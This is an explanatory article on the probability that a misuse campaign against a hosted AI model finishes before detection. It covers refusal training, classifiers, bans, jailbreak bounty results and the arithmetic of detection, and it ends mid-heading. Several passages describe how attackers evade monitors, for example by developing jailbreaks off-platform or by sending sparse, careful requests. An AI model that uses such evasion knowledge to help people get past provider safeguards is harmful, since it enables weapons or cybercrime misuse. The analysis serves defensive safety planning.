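# Survival probability of a misuse campaign when every attempt risks detection

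## What a misuse campaign is and how providers watch for it

A misuse campaign is one actor's whole effort to get the answers needed for a harmful project from an AI service. The actor might be a small group that wants to build a biological weapon but lacks the expertise, or a criminal who wants to break into company networks. The service is a large language model, a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in text, which a company runs on its own computers and offers to customers. Each request the actor sends as part of the campaign is an attempt. The company can inspect every attempt and close the account if it recognises one as misuse. An actor whose account is closed for misuse counts as caught.

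The survival probability of a campaign is the chance that the actor collects every answer the project needs before the company stops the campaign. It depends on how likely a single attempt is to get the actor caught, how many answers the project needs, and how much losing an account hinders someone who may be able to open another.

### Hosted models and accounts

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on hosted models, which means the trained network stays on machines the provider controls and customers never receive a copy. Customers either sign in to an account and type into a website or app, or write software that sends requests through an API (application programming interface), which identifies the account by a key. Either way, the request and the answer pass through the provider's systems, where other programs can read them.

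A business that builds a product on the API may serve thousands of people through one account, and banning its key would cut them all off. OpenAI therefore lets such a business attach an identifier for each end user, so that enforcement can target individual users, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on a model released in September 2026. Anthropic accepts user IDs for the same purpose and lets the business decide whether to send them.

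### The layers of safeguards

In refusal training, the developer trains a model before release to decline requests that its policies prohibit. This behaviour is learned and can fail. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 97.3% of a set of adversarial requests about high-risk biology, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. The gap exaggerates the difference in everyday use, because OpenAI had attacker models write these requests to get past earlier GPT models. But half of the requests came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so memorised examples cannot explain the whole improvement.

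Classifiers are separate models that read the traffic. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes two that a hypothetical developer might use. An input classifier reads every request and rejects harmful ones before they reach the main model. An output classifier then reads the request and the answer together and blocks the answer if it is harmful. Both also log the incident. OpenAI's version has two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and if it does, a second model places the answer in a catalogue of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder intervention, in which a hit from a classifier can cause the system to add instructions to the model's prompt that steer the answer without stopping it.

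Providers review logs later because some misuse looks innocent when each exchange is viewed alone. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for a rule that took effect in June 2026. The company now keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of most business customers who had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. Programs can then search the stored traffic for patterns. In one method Anthropic uses, software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together, which can reveal an account whose requests are harmful only in aggregate.

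Human reviewers usually come in after a program has flagged something, to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Their access can be limited. By default, no Anthropic employee can read a retained conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in some cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. OpenAI gives accounts that cross a risk threshold a deeper automated review and sends them to a person only in certain cases. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which flags go to the customer's own staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to look at them. This suits a bank with strict rules about who may see its data, but it means that the person judging the flag works for the organisation whose account produced it.

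A ban is the last of several sanctions. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. A human decides whether the case is serious enough to report to the authorities. Short of a ban, OpenAI may monitor an account more closely or restrict what it can do, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a setting for higher-risk accounts in which the model refuses a wider range of requests. Bans are common. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 and 52,000 appeals, of which 1,700 succeeded. Those bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so the total doesn't show how many accounts belonged to a campaign in the sense used here.

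### Refusing, blocking, flagging and banning

People often run together four outcomes that have very different consequences for a campaign.

| Outcome | What produces it | What the user notices | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model, through its training | The model declines, or gives a deliberately limited answer | Nothing, unless a monitor also records the request |
| Block | A classifier outside the model | The request fails or the answer stops | Often a log entry; the account still works |
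| Flag | An automated monitor | Possibly nothing, and the answer may still arrive | A record that may or may not lead to action |
| Ban | The provider, through staff or an automatic rule | The account stops working | An actor who needs another way in |

A single request can lead to several of these outcomes. In Clymer and colleagues' design, every block is also a flag, because the classifier logs whatever it stops. But a monitor can flag an answer after the user has received it, and a model can refuse a request without any monitor flagging it. The actor is caught only when the provider acts on a flag by closing the account.

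A crossword shows why the record matters. Suppose a newspaper offers subscribers a puzzle assistant that gives hints but refuses to give solutions. If the refusal fails one time in twenty, a reader who keeps asking for 14 across will get the answer after about twenty tries on average. This takes a few minutes of typing, and nobody at the newspaper will know. Now suppose the newspaper logs every request for a solution and cancels the subscription when an editor spots a run of them. The assistant refuses as often as before, but the reader now risks losing the subscription with every try, including the ones that fail.

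We can therefore conclude little about a campaign from a high refusal rate unless we know what the provider does with the refused requests. The same is true of tests of the full set of safeguards. OpenAI reports that in tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, Astra's safeguarded configuration turned away 82.9% of the requests it should have turned away. This figure counts blocks and refusals together, and it doesn't measure how soon someone who kept sending such requests would lose their account.

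### One successful attempt and a finished project

A jailbreak is an input designed to get past a model's safeguards and obtain help that the provider's policies prohibit. A universal jailbreak is a method that works on nearly any harmful question. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model built on deep learning, and aims to make them hard to discover. Its automated searches on Astra, which used information that outsiders lack, found new jailbreaks, and the company then added mitigations.

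The success rate of a single jailbreak attempt is a poor guide to whether a project succeeds. Someone who needs one fact can stop at the first useful answer. But a person who needs guidance through months of laboratory work must return whenever an experiment fails, with a new question that depends on what went wrong. They have to succeed repeatedly, and each attempt, useful or not, gives the monitors another chance to detect them. Their odds can therefore be very bad even when the same success rate per attempt makes getting a single fact very likely.

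OpenAI relies on this difference in its biological safeguards. It worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of defence because it supposes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. The company calls this a hypothesis, and the case for relying on bans depends on it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI assesses risk across whole operations for the further reason that a user can combine individually permitted steps into a harmful workflow.

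Test results can overstate or understate how well safeguards would hold up against a long campaign. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, an automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help every time. That standard is sensible when the attacker needs only one answer, but it is too strict for a long campaign, because a single success counts as defeat and no ban ever ends the attempts early. Clymer and colleagues propose a measure that better reflects a campaign's progress. They would have a red team, people whose job is to attack the safeguards, work through a set of harmful requests, and would plot how many each member has fulfilled against the time spent.

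Once an actor has a working universal jailbreak, the hundredth answer may be as easy to get as the first, so a low initial success rate no longer offers much protection. The remaining obstacle is the chance that a monitor flags one of the attempts and the provider acts on it.

### Where the question came from

The debate over whether bans can make up for unreliable models took shape on AI safety forums in the winter of 2023–24. In December, O'Gara's *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023) argued for research on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to behave as intended on inputs designed to make it fail. A decade of work and thousands of papers had mostly produced defences that later attacks broke, and O'Gara expected malicious users to get dangerous help from future models unless this changed. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris replied in January 2024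 with *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They agreed that robustness would help but doubted that a provider needed much more of it than models already had. In their plan, customers prove their identity before using a model with strong biology knowledge, several different monitoring models score the traffic, experts read the most suspicious requests, and the provider bans anyone the experts find seeking help with a weapon or trying to jailbreak the model. An actor who needs hundreds of answers must then get past the model and the monitors every time, and has little chance to practise because one failed attempt may end their access. On their illustrative figures, monitors that miss most individual requests would still catch nearly every campaign. O'Gara had already acknowledged that the task might be easier for a provider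 that can watch and block its users, but noted that monitors are models too and that attackers have repeatedly found ways to fool them.

The dispute depends mainly on whether someone who can defeat the main model can also defeat the monitors consistently, without practising against them. The January post contains no experiments on this and ends with a wish for some. Its other main assumption is that misuse takes many requests, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris themselves noted that a model able to give a few exceptionally good answers would undermine it. Practice has since moved towards both sides. OpenAI now relies on refusals, blocks and bans together for its general biological safeguards, and its newest models refuse adversarial requests far more reliably than their predecessors.

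### Only models that a provider can watch

None of this applies to a model that people can download, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris exclude such models. A user who runs a copy on private hardware has no account to lose, no classifier monitors the traffic unless the user installs one, and further training can remove the model's refusals. The provider has zero chance of detecting any attempt. If a downloadable model can supply all the answers, the survival probability of a campaign against a hosted model doesn't predict whether the project as a whole will fail.

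Even on hosted models, how much the provider can see varies. Some business customers can, for now, use Anthropic's strongest generally available models without the company retaining their traffic. Anthropic's *Covered Models* specifies that real-time classifiers and account enforcement still apply to these customers. But without stored requests, Anthropic can't later search across them for misuse that no single request reveals.

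## How small detection chances add up over many attempts

The simplest calculation gives every attempt the same probability d, the detection chance, of getting the actor caught. Assume for now that every attempt also yields a useful answer unless the provider catches the actor, so a campaign that needs N useful answers takes exactly N attempts.

An actor gets through one attempt with probability 1 − d. Getting through two means surviving the first and then the second, which has probability (1 − d) × (1 − d), and each further attempt multiplies the result by 1 − d again. The survival probability S is therefore:

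S = (1 − d)^N

In the example of the newspaper's puzzle assistant, suppose the editor spots one in every twenty requests for an answer and cancels the reader's subscription. A reader who asks only for 14 across has a 95% chance of going undetected, but a reader who asks for all thirty answers, one at a time, has a 21% chance of getting them all without being caught.

Computer network defenders knew this idea long before chatbots. Richard Bejtlich argued in a 2009 TaoSecurity blog post, *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, that a defender needs to notice only one sign of an intruder to start responding, and that the chance of noticing grows as the intrusion spreads. He was answering the common complaint that an intruder needs only one weak point while the defender must protect everything. Bejtlich added that his argument holds only where the defender can see what is happening. A provider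 of a hosted model can see how its model is being used.

### The example of 100 requests

In their plan for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Shlegeris use this formula to work out how reliable the monitoring has to be. In their example, the experts can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests to a separate biology service. Nearly all the customers are harmless, so the false positive rate (the share of harmless requests that the monitors flag) is also about 0.1%. A catastrophic project takes 100 requests. A competent actor keeps most of them from reaching the experts, but each one has a 5% chance of reaching them and leading to a ban and a report to the FBI. Then S is 0.95^100, or 0.59%, and the provider stops 99.4% of such campaigns before the actor gets all the answers.

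These monitors miss 19 harmful requests in 20, but a harmful request is still fifty times as likely as an ordinary one to reach an expert. If the experts instead read a random 0.1% of the traffic, d would be 0.1% and about 90% of campaigns would finish. So the plan can work with poor monitors, as long as they are considerably better than random selection.

The 5% is only an illustration, but the paper proposes testing the system by having red teams who know the general design of the safeguards try to get about 50 varied requests through, and accepting it only if the teams would very probably be caught. At d = 5%, the provider would catch 92% of such efforts. Catching 99% would require a d of about 8.8%.

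The 99.4% depends on several simplifications besides the assumption that every uncaught attempt is useful:

- Attempts are independent, so surviving one tells us nothing about the next.
- The detection chance is the same for every attempt and every actor, although in practice some actors are much harder to spot than others.
- A ban follows immediately and is final. Nobody collects more answers while a reviewer works through a queue, and nobody comes back with a new account.
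- Only one actor is trying.

### How low the detection chance can go

Setting S to 1% and solving for d gives d = 1 − 0.01^(1/N). The answer depends enormously on the length of the campaign.

| Answers needed (N) | Detection chance that holds S to 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.46% |

A provider has to catch nearly every attempt to reliably stop someone who needs only one answer, but it can miss more than 99% of attempts and be just as likely to stop a campaign that needs a thousand answers.

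The probability of survival, S, falls to one half after about 14 attempts when d is 5%, 69 when it is 1%, and 693 when it is 0.1%. For small d, S is close to e^(−dN), where e is about 2.718, so it depends mainly on the product dN. This product is the average number of times the provider would catch the actor if detection didn't end the campaign. In the example of 100 requests, it is five, so few actors would avoid detection.

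Compounding also magnifies any mistake about d. Suppose the monitors send 5% of harmful requests to an expert, as in the example, but the expert recognises only half of them as misuse. The detection chance is then 2.5%, and survival rises from 0.59% to 8%, so halving d makes survival more than thirteen times as likely. At d = 1%, 37% of campaigns finish. To claim that it stops 99.4% of campaigns, a provider therefore needs a much better estimate of d than "about 5%".

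An error in N can distort the estimate to a similar degree. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest that if a model gave exceptionally good answers, between 1 and 30 requests might be dangerous, though they doubt that this kind of help matters much for bioterrorism. With d still at 5%, a campaign that needs 30 answers survives 21% of the time, and one that needs 10 survives 60% of the time. A commenter on the version of the post on the forum LessWrong, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, worried that a handful of requests might be enough if a model were better than human experts in a dangerous field. A campaign that needs five answers survives 77% of the time at the same d, and reducing that to 1% would require monitors that catch 60% of attempts. The provider would then need something close to the robust models that the plan was meant to make unnecessary.

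### Attempts that fail unnoticed

Many attempts end in a refusal or a block that nobody acts on. The useful-answer chance, a, is the probability that an attempt yields a needed answer without getting the actor caught. The remaining probability, 1 − a − d, is the chance that an attempt yields nothing useful and leaves the account open.

If retries carry no penalty, the actor loses only time to such failures. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of how researchers count successful attacks, illustrates this with a request that succeeds on 1% of tries. The chance of at least one success rises to about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 400, even though the model is as likely to refuse on the last try as on the first. This is the survival formula with the roles exchanged, because the defence now has to hold every time. The figures assume independent tries with a fixed chance of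 success, which the study warns may not be true of attackers who adapt.

Once retries carry a risk, collecting an answer becomes a race between getting it and getting caught. Let p be the probability that the actor wins the race. On the next attempt they win outright with probability a. With probability 1 − a − d nothing happens, and they are back where they started with the same chance p. So p = a + (1 − a − d)p, which rearranges to:

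p = a / (a + d)

The unnoticed failures don't affect the odds, because they make the race longer without favouring either side. The dice game craps works the same way. A player whose first roll is a 4 keeps rolling two dice until another 4 wins or a 7 loses. Three of the 36 combinations make 4 and six make 7, so the player wins with probability 3/9, or one third. The other 27 combinations affect only how long the round lasts.

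A campaign has to win this race once for every answer it needs:

S = (a / (a + d))^N

If no attempt is wasted, a equals 1 − d and the formula reduces to the first one. Otherwise the actor's odds are worse, often much worse. For example, a campaign that needs ten useful answers and faces a 5% chance of detection per attempt survives 60% of the time if every uncaught attempt is useful, but only 1.7% of the time if one attempt in ten is.

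Collecting ten answers when one attempt in ten is useful should take about 100 attempts, and an actor survives 100 attempts at a 5% detection risk only 0.59% of the time. The second figure is higher than this because some actors happen to collect their answers quickly, and quick campaigns are more likely to survive. Those that survive take about 67 attempts on average.

### The break-even rule

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by a gives S = 1 / (1 + d/a)^N. Apart from the length of the campaign, survival depends only on the ratio of the detection chance to the useful-answer chance. The defender is favoured, in the sense that most campaigns fail, when

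d/a > 2^(1/N) − 1

For anything but very short campaigns the right-hand side is roughly 0.69/N.

| Answers needed (N) | Break-even ratio d/a | Useful answers per catch at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.072 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.0070 | 144 |
| 1,000 | 0.00069 | 1,442 |

An actor who needs a hundred answers is more likely to be caught than to get them all, even if each attempt is 140 times as likely to succeed as to get them caught. If they needed just one answer, the odds would favor the provider only if an attempt were more likely to get them caught than to succeed.

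Even odds of stopping a campaign would be a terrible standard for biological weapons. To hold survival to 1%, the ratio must be at least 100^(1/N) − 1, which is about 4.6/N for long campaigns. That is less than seven times the break-even ratio, so the gap between a safeguard that stops half of long campaigns and one that stops 99% is smaller than it sounds.

### Why refusals and detection strengthen each other

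A provider can raise d/a by catching more attempts (raising d) or by making fewer of them useful (lowering a), and halving a raises the ratio as much as doubling d. Each measure is weak alone. With refusals but no detection, d is zero and a patient actor always finishes, however small a is. With detection but no refusals, the actor risks detection only once for each answer. When a provider uses both, each refusal forces the actor to risk detection again to get an answer.

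OpenAI's refusal rates for adversarial biology requests, 97.3% for Astra and 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, show how large the effect could be. Suppose every request that isn't refused produces a useful answer, a campaign needs 100 answers, and each request has a 0.1% chance of detection. Then 90% of campaigns using Sol would survive, but only 2.6% of those using Astra. The comparison is rough because of where the requests came from, and because an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless. But in this example, the same monitoring is far more effective with Astra because its refusals force a campaign to make more requests.

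The benefit depends on failed attempts also putting the actor at risk. Suppose a provider's monitors examine only the answers the model gives. If the model answers a fraction g of harmful requests and the monitors catch a fraction c of those answers, then a = g(1 − c) and d = gc. The ratio d/a is c/(1 − c), which does not depend on g, so better refusals would slow the campaign without making it more likely to fail. The plan from Greenblatt and Shlegeris avoids this problem because it also bans people for attempted jailbreaks.

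Greenblatt and Shlegeris point out that openly refusing suspicious requests also lets users iterate, because they learn that something about the request needs to change. If the actor learns from refusals, the value of a rises over the campaign, whereas the formula holds it fixed. The two suggest that the provider could try to detect this iteration and ban the user.

Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers show most clearly how much very strong refusals could help a weak monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 while paid testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. If finding such an attack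 counts as the useful outcome, a is about 1 in 198,000. If each attempt had also carried a 0.1% chance of a permanent ban, an actor would find the vulnerability before being banned about 0.5% of the time. Even with a 0.01% chance of a ban per attempt, the actor would succeed only about 5% of the time.

A rate estimated from one discovery is unreliable. An older version of the system had more high-risk vulnerabilities, 13 in 695,000 attempts, and the same calculation at a 0.1% detection chance gives 1.8%. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the single discovery, but it does assume that the search takes place on the monitored service. An actor who arrives with a method developed elsewhere avoids most of the search and the detection risk that comes with it. Finding an attack that works on most questions also moves a towards 1 − d for the rest of the campaign, so the original formula applies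 again.

### When many actors try

Greenblatt and Shlegeris raise an objection to their own example. Perhaps more than 200 people will try to build a weapon with the model's help, and one of them will get lucky. To prevent this, the provider has to stop every campaign. If M independent campaigns each survive with probability S, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − S)^M. For 200 campaigns at 0.59% each, that is about 70%.

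Raising d from 5% to only 9.4% would cut the chance that any of the 200 campaigns succeeds from 70% to 1%, because the increase applies to each of the 100 attempts in every campaign. Shorter campaigns require a higher detection chance. If ten answers were enough, d would have to be 63% to achieve the same 1%.

One reply is that the provider can react. Under a suggested rule, it would have to either close its biology service or make its monitoring substantially more reliable if more than three FBI investigations into attempted bioweapon construction with its models were open at once. It could improve monitoring by, for example, paying for more human review and charging more for access.

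The rule works well on their own numbers. Suppose the 200 campaigns happen one after another, and every catch opens an investigation that stays open. The rule takes effect at the fourth catch. The chance that any campaign succeeds before then is 1 − 0.9941^4, or about 2.3%, compared with 70% without the rule. Starting together doesn't help the actors either. If all 200 send their first request on the same morning, about ten will be caught on that request, when nobody has more than one answer. The company then has until the fastest remaining actor gets the hundredth answer to do something about the service. That could take months if the questions arise from laboratory work, or an afternoon if they don't.

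But the rule works only if monitors detect early campaigns before one succeeds. If the monitors can't detect some method, everyone who uses it can finish without adding to the number of investigations. A company with no open investigations can't tell from that alone whether nobody is trying or its monitors are failing.

The rule also counts investigations, and recent practice suggests that providers ban many people without starting one. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons and make poisons since the summer of 2025. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the incidents to the authorities, and the law didn't require it to. Many of these people may have been curious or joking, but under a limit of three investigations, OpenAI's reports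 would have added nothing to the count.

Detection can lead to a ban without a police referral even when the danger is real. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned an account in June 2025 after its misuse systems detected it, but didn't refer the owner to the police. Canadian police allege that she killed eight people the following February. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a policy of notifying law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Someone in the early months of a biological project could pose a credible risk that isn't yet imminent.

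A provider could count its own confirmed cases instead of waiting for the FBI. Anthropic already responds to such cases. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that it used what it learned from each operation it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. The difficulty is deciding what to count. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that the company found about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning biological activity in 30 days. Anthropic couldn't be certain whether the people behind them meant harm or were doing legitimate science, and those in its published case studies were working scientists. A limit of three would close the service within days if every ambiguous effort counted, but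 the service might never reach that limit if only proven weapons projects counted.

Clymer and colleagues propose a trigger based on red-teaming rather than on catching real actors. Their hypothetical developer keeps a red team searching for holes while the model is on sale, and uses the results to estimate risk by multiplying the expected number of campaigns by the chance that each succeeds and the damage it would do. If the estimate is on course to exceed a set limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To test whether a month is fast enough, they simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, and with their example settings the risk takes three months to cross the limit. This approach can reveal a blind spot that no investigation would. However, it assumes that the red team finds the method about as soon as the criminals do, and the simulation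 also assumes that news of a working jailbreak attracts no additional actors. If it did, M and S would rise together.

Cybercrime needs a different calculation because a criminal profits from each answer and doesn't need to collect a hundred. The useful quantity is the average number of answers an actor gets before being caught, which is a/d. At a detection chance of 5% with no wasted attempts, it is 19. Greenblatt and Shlegeris guess that a provider could keep the damage below $100 million by answering fewer than 100,000 cybercrime requests in total, and they conclude that monitoring can be less reliable here than in biology. That depends on how many people try. With a thousand hackers, the limit allows 100 answers each, which requires a d/a of only 1%. But Greenblatt and Shlegeris also note that thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay. With ten thousand hackers, the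 limit falls to ten answers each and d/a must be 10%, about twice the ratio in the biology example, even if nobody opens a second account. As a fallback, they suggest estimating the total volume of cybercrime requests and requiring proof of identity once the likely damage reaches a threshold.

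## Measuring the chance that one attempt is caught

The calculations so far take the detection chance d as given. Before an attempt gets an actor caught, a monitor has to flag it, a person or an automatic rule has to act on the flag, and the action has to stop the actor. Let f be the chance that a monitor flags a harmful attempt, r the chance that the provider acts on the flag, and b the chance that the action stops the actor. Then:

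d = f × r × b

For a warning, b is close to zero, because the account still works. For now, closing the account counts as stopping the actor, although an actor who can open another one may continue.

We can't infer d, the chance that one attempt is caught, from a high flag rate alone. Suppose a monitor reads conversations after they finish and flags 90% of harmful attempts. The actor already has the answer when the flag appears, so d depends on what the provider does with its flags.

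| What the provider does | r | b | d | Survival, 10 answers | Survival, 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the account on every flag | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1 in 10 billion | Effectively zero |
| Acts on half the flags, always with a ban | 50% | 100% | 45% | 0.25% | Effectively zero |
| Acts on 1 flag in 20, with a ban 4 times in 5 | 5% | 80% | 3.6% | 69% | 2.6% |
| Acts on 1 flag in 1,000, always with a ban | 0.1% | 100% | 0.09% | 99% | 91% |

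All four providers could truthfully advertise a 90% flag rate.

The actor does worse if the monitor works in real time and blocks whatever it flags. Only the 10% of attempts that it doesn't flag then yield an answer, so a is 10%. With d still at 3.6%, a campaign that needs ten answers survives 4.6% of the time instead of 69%, because it has to make about ten times as many attempts.

Averages for f and r can also overstate how well a provider detects misuse. Reviewers tend to start with the most suspicious flags, and a careful actor's requests are probably near the bottom of the queue, so r for that actor may be far below the average. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest that experts could also read some requests at random, or at least a few from every user. Their 5% example simplifies this part of the chain by treating any harmful request that reaches the experts as caught, which sets r and b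 to 100%.

### Red-team tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Many of the published figures come from tests of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's programs for blocking requests and answers that fall under a written list of forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a two-month bounty programme that measured blocking by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get a guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

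The team also ran a random sample of the testers' requests against the model with different layers in place. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with refusal training. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. These success rates are closer to a measure of a, the chance of a useful answer, than of d. If a were 0.5%, a provider could limit a campaign that needs ten useful answers to a 1% chance of survival with a d of only 0.3%. But the sample mixes failed experiments with working methods, and someone who already has a working method would succeed far more often.

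For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case. This was also a test of blocking. The 339 had all got past the first question, so the four who got all eight answers are a larger share of them than of everyone who tried.

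Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even participants who had already answered seven questions spent at least three hours on the last one. Because each new question takes more adjustment and more attempts, *a* may be well below 1 − *d* even for a method that works on most questions.

Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the classifiers' 2026 successor in about 198,000 attempts. That is the lowest rate among the four systems Cunningham and colleagues compared, but the evidence for an improvement is weak. At the oldest system's rate, testers would expect to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Bounty testers found no jailbreak that got an earlier two-stage version to answer every question, but experts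 outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The same paper reports a "flag rate" of 0.05% on a month of customer traffic. This is the share of all requests that the system would refuse, and most of the refused requests presumably come from harmless users. The rate therefore mainly measures how much the system would disrupt legitimate customers. It doesn't measure f, the share of harmful attempts that a monitor flags.

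### Block rates in the ASL-3 report

AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is the set of protections Anthropic requires for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use such weapons. Its May 2025 report assumes that such a person would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and gives these results for the classifiers it was about to release:

| Test set | Share blocked |
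|---|---|
| 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Attacks that had drawn detailed harmful answers in an earlier bounty | 98.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert questions | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a public set of proxy questions on hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |

All four rows measure blocking. The last two look worse than they are, because those sets exclude the most dangerous questions and Anthropic did not expect to block everything in them. The first two rows cover known attacks, and a capable actor would look for a new one.

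The report also describes slower, more powerful classifiers that search traffic offline for jailbreaks the real-time system missed. Anthropic planned to test how well they identified bounty testers who had got through, but the public version of the report gives no result. Such a test would measure f for the attempts that produced answers, which are the ones that advance a campaign.

When a monitor finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic can retrain its classifiers. In one experiment, training on variations of the attacks from the first half of a bounty cut the success rate of attacks from the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier takes under an hour, but deploying it can take days. Retraining lowers *a* for everyone who uses the method, including people nobody has flagged, but it leaves their accounts open.

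Some answers that get past a classifier are also of little use. Anthropic gave 24 novices two or three days to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unrestricted model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the unrestricted group did significantly better. The groups were small and the trial tested only one jailbreak, which Anthropic warns may not be typical. But the result suggests that counting every answered request as a success will overstate *a*.

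### Hours needed to defeat a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with their developers, reports how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. They had broken every system they tested, but the time required varied. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The experts broke the first in about 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, and the second took them more than seven hours. The time also depended on the subject of the request. One system took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests, because its developer had concentrated its defences on biology.

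Davies calls time a rough metric. It measures resistance to blocking and refusal. The figures don't show whether a monitor flagged the team's requests or how soon a provider would have banned an ordinary customer for sending them.

### Enforcement in the 2026 system cards

System cards describe more of the chain from flag to ban. OpenAI backs up Astra's refusals, blocks and bans with offline detection, and its threat model for cyberattacks includes repeated attempts. But Astra's 97.3% refusal rate on adversarial biology requests comes from a test without the production safeguards, so it measures refusal alone. In a separate community safety policy, OpenAI says enforcement may include disabling an account. These documents show that r and b are above zero for some flags, but don't give their values.

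Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how a provider can act on nearly every flag without catching anyone. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. When the cybersecurity or biology safeguards flag a request, the system passes it to another model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of interactions. The rerouting has an r close to 100%. Its b is zero because the user loses the stronger model's answer but keeps the account. Any ban has to come from another process, such as the offline monitoring Anthropic lists among Fable's other safeguards.

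Anthropic also set Fable's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A wider margin raises f but makes each flag weaker evidence of bad intent, so the provider has less reason to close an account over a single flag. Even a ban may do little against a well-resourced opponent. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong commentary on the release, calls bans on individual accounts almost useless against foreign adversaries.

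### Why the tests rarely give d

Developers usually let testers continue after a block because they want to find as many weaknesses as possible. In the first Constitutional Classifiers programme, a participant counted as active only after at least 15 requests and three blocks. All 183 active participants therefore kept going after blocks that might have led to a customer losing their account. Cunningham and colleagues counted only testers who had more than 5% of their requests refused. In the public demo, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them.

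A provider could use the logs to work out when a given banning rule would have stopped each tester. A rule that closed an account at the third block would eventually have caught all 183 active participants. It would also have banned almost everyone else. That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so an average customer would have reached a third block after about seven requests.

A deeper problem with replaying the logs is that people behave differently when mistakes have no consequences. A tester can send a crude request to see what happens, while someone who fears a ban would practise elsewhere and send fewer, more careful ones. Block rates from such testing therefore probably overstate f for a careful actor. The feedback testers get biases the results in the other direction, because it makes their answers better than a real actor's would be. In the demo, participants learned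 from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real actor would have to follow the instructions to find out.

The number of attempts per hour of effort also varies. Participants in the demo averaged about 81 chats an hour, and testers of the 2026 system made about 114 attempts an hour. Software could send far more, while someone waiting for laboratory results might send one a day. At the demo's average pace, the winners' 50 hours come to roughly 4,000 chats. If each chat had carried a 0.1% chance of a ban, fewer than 2% of such efforts would have reached 4,000 chats without one.

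Ban totals alone don't give the chance that one attempt is caught. Calculating that rate from Anthropic's 1.45 million bans would also require the number of harmful attempts behind them.

### A test with enforcement switched on

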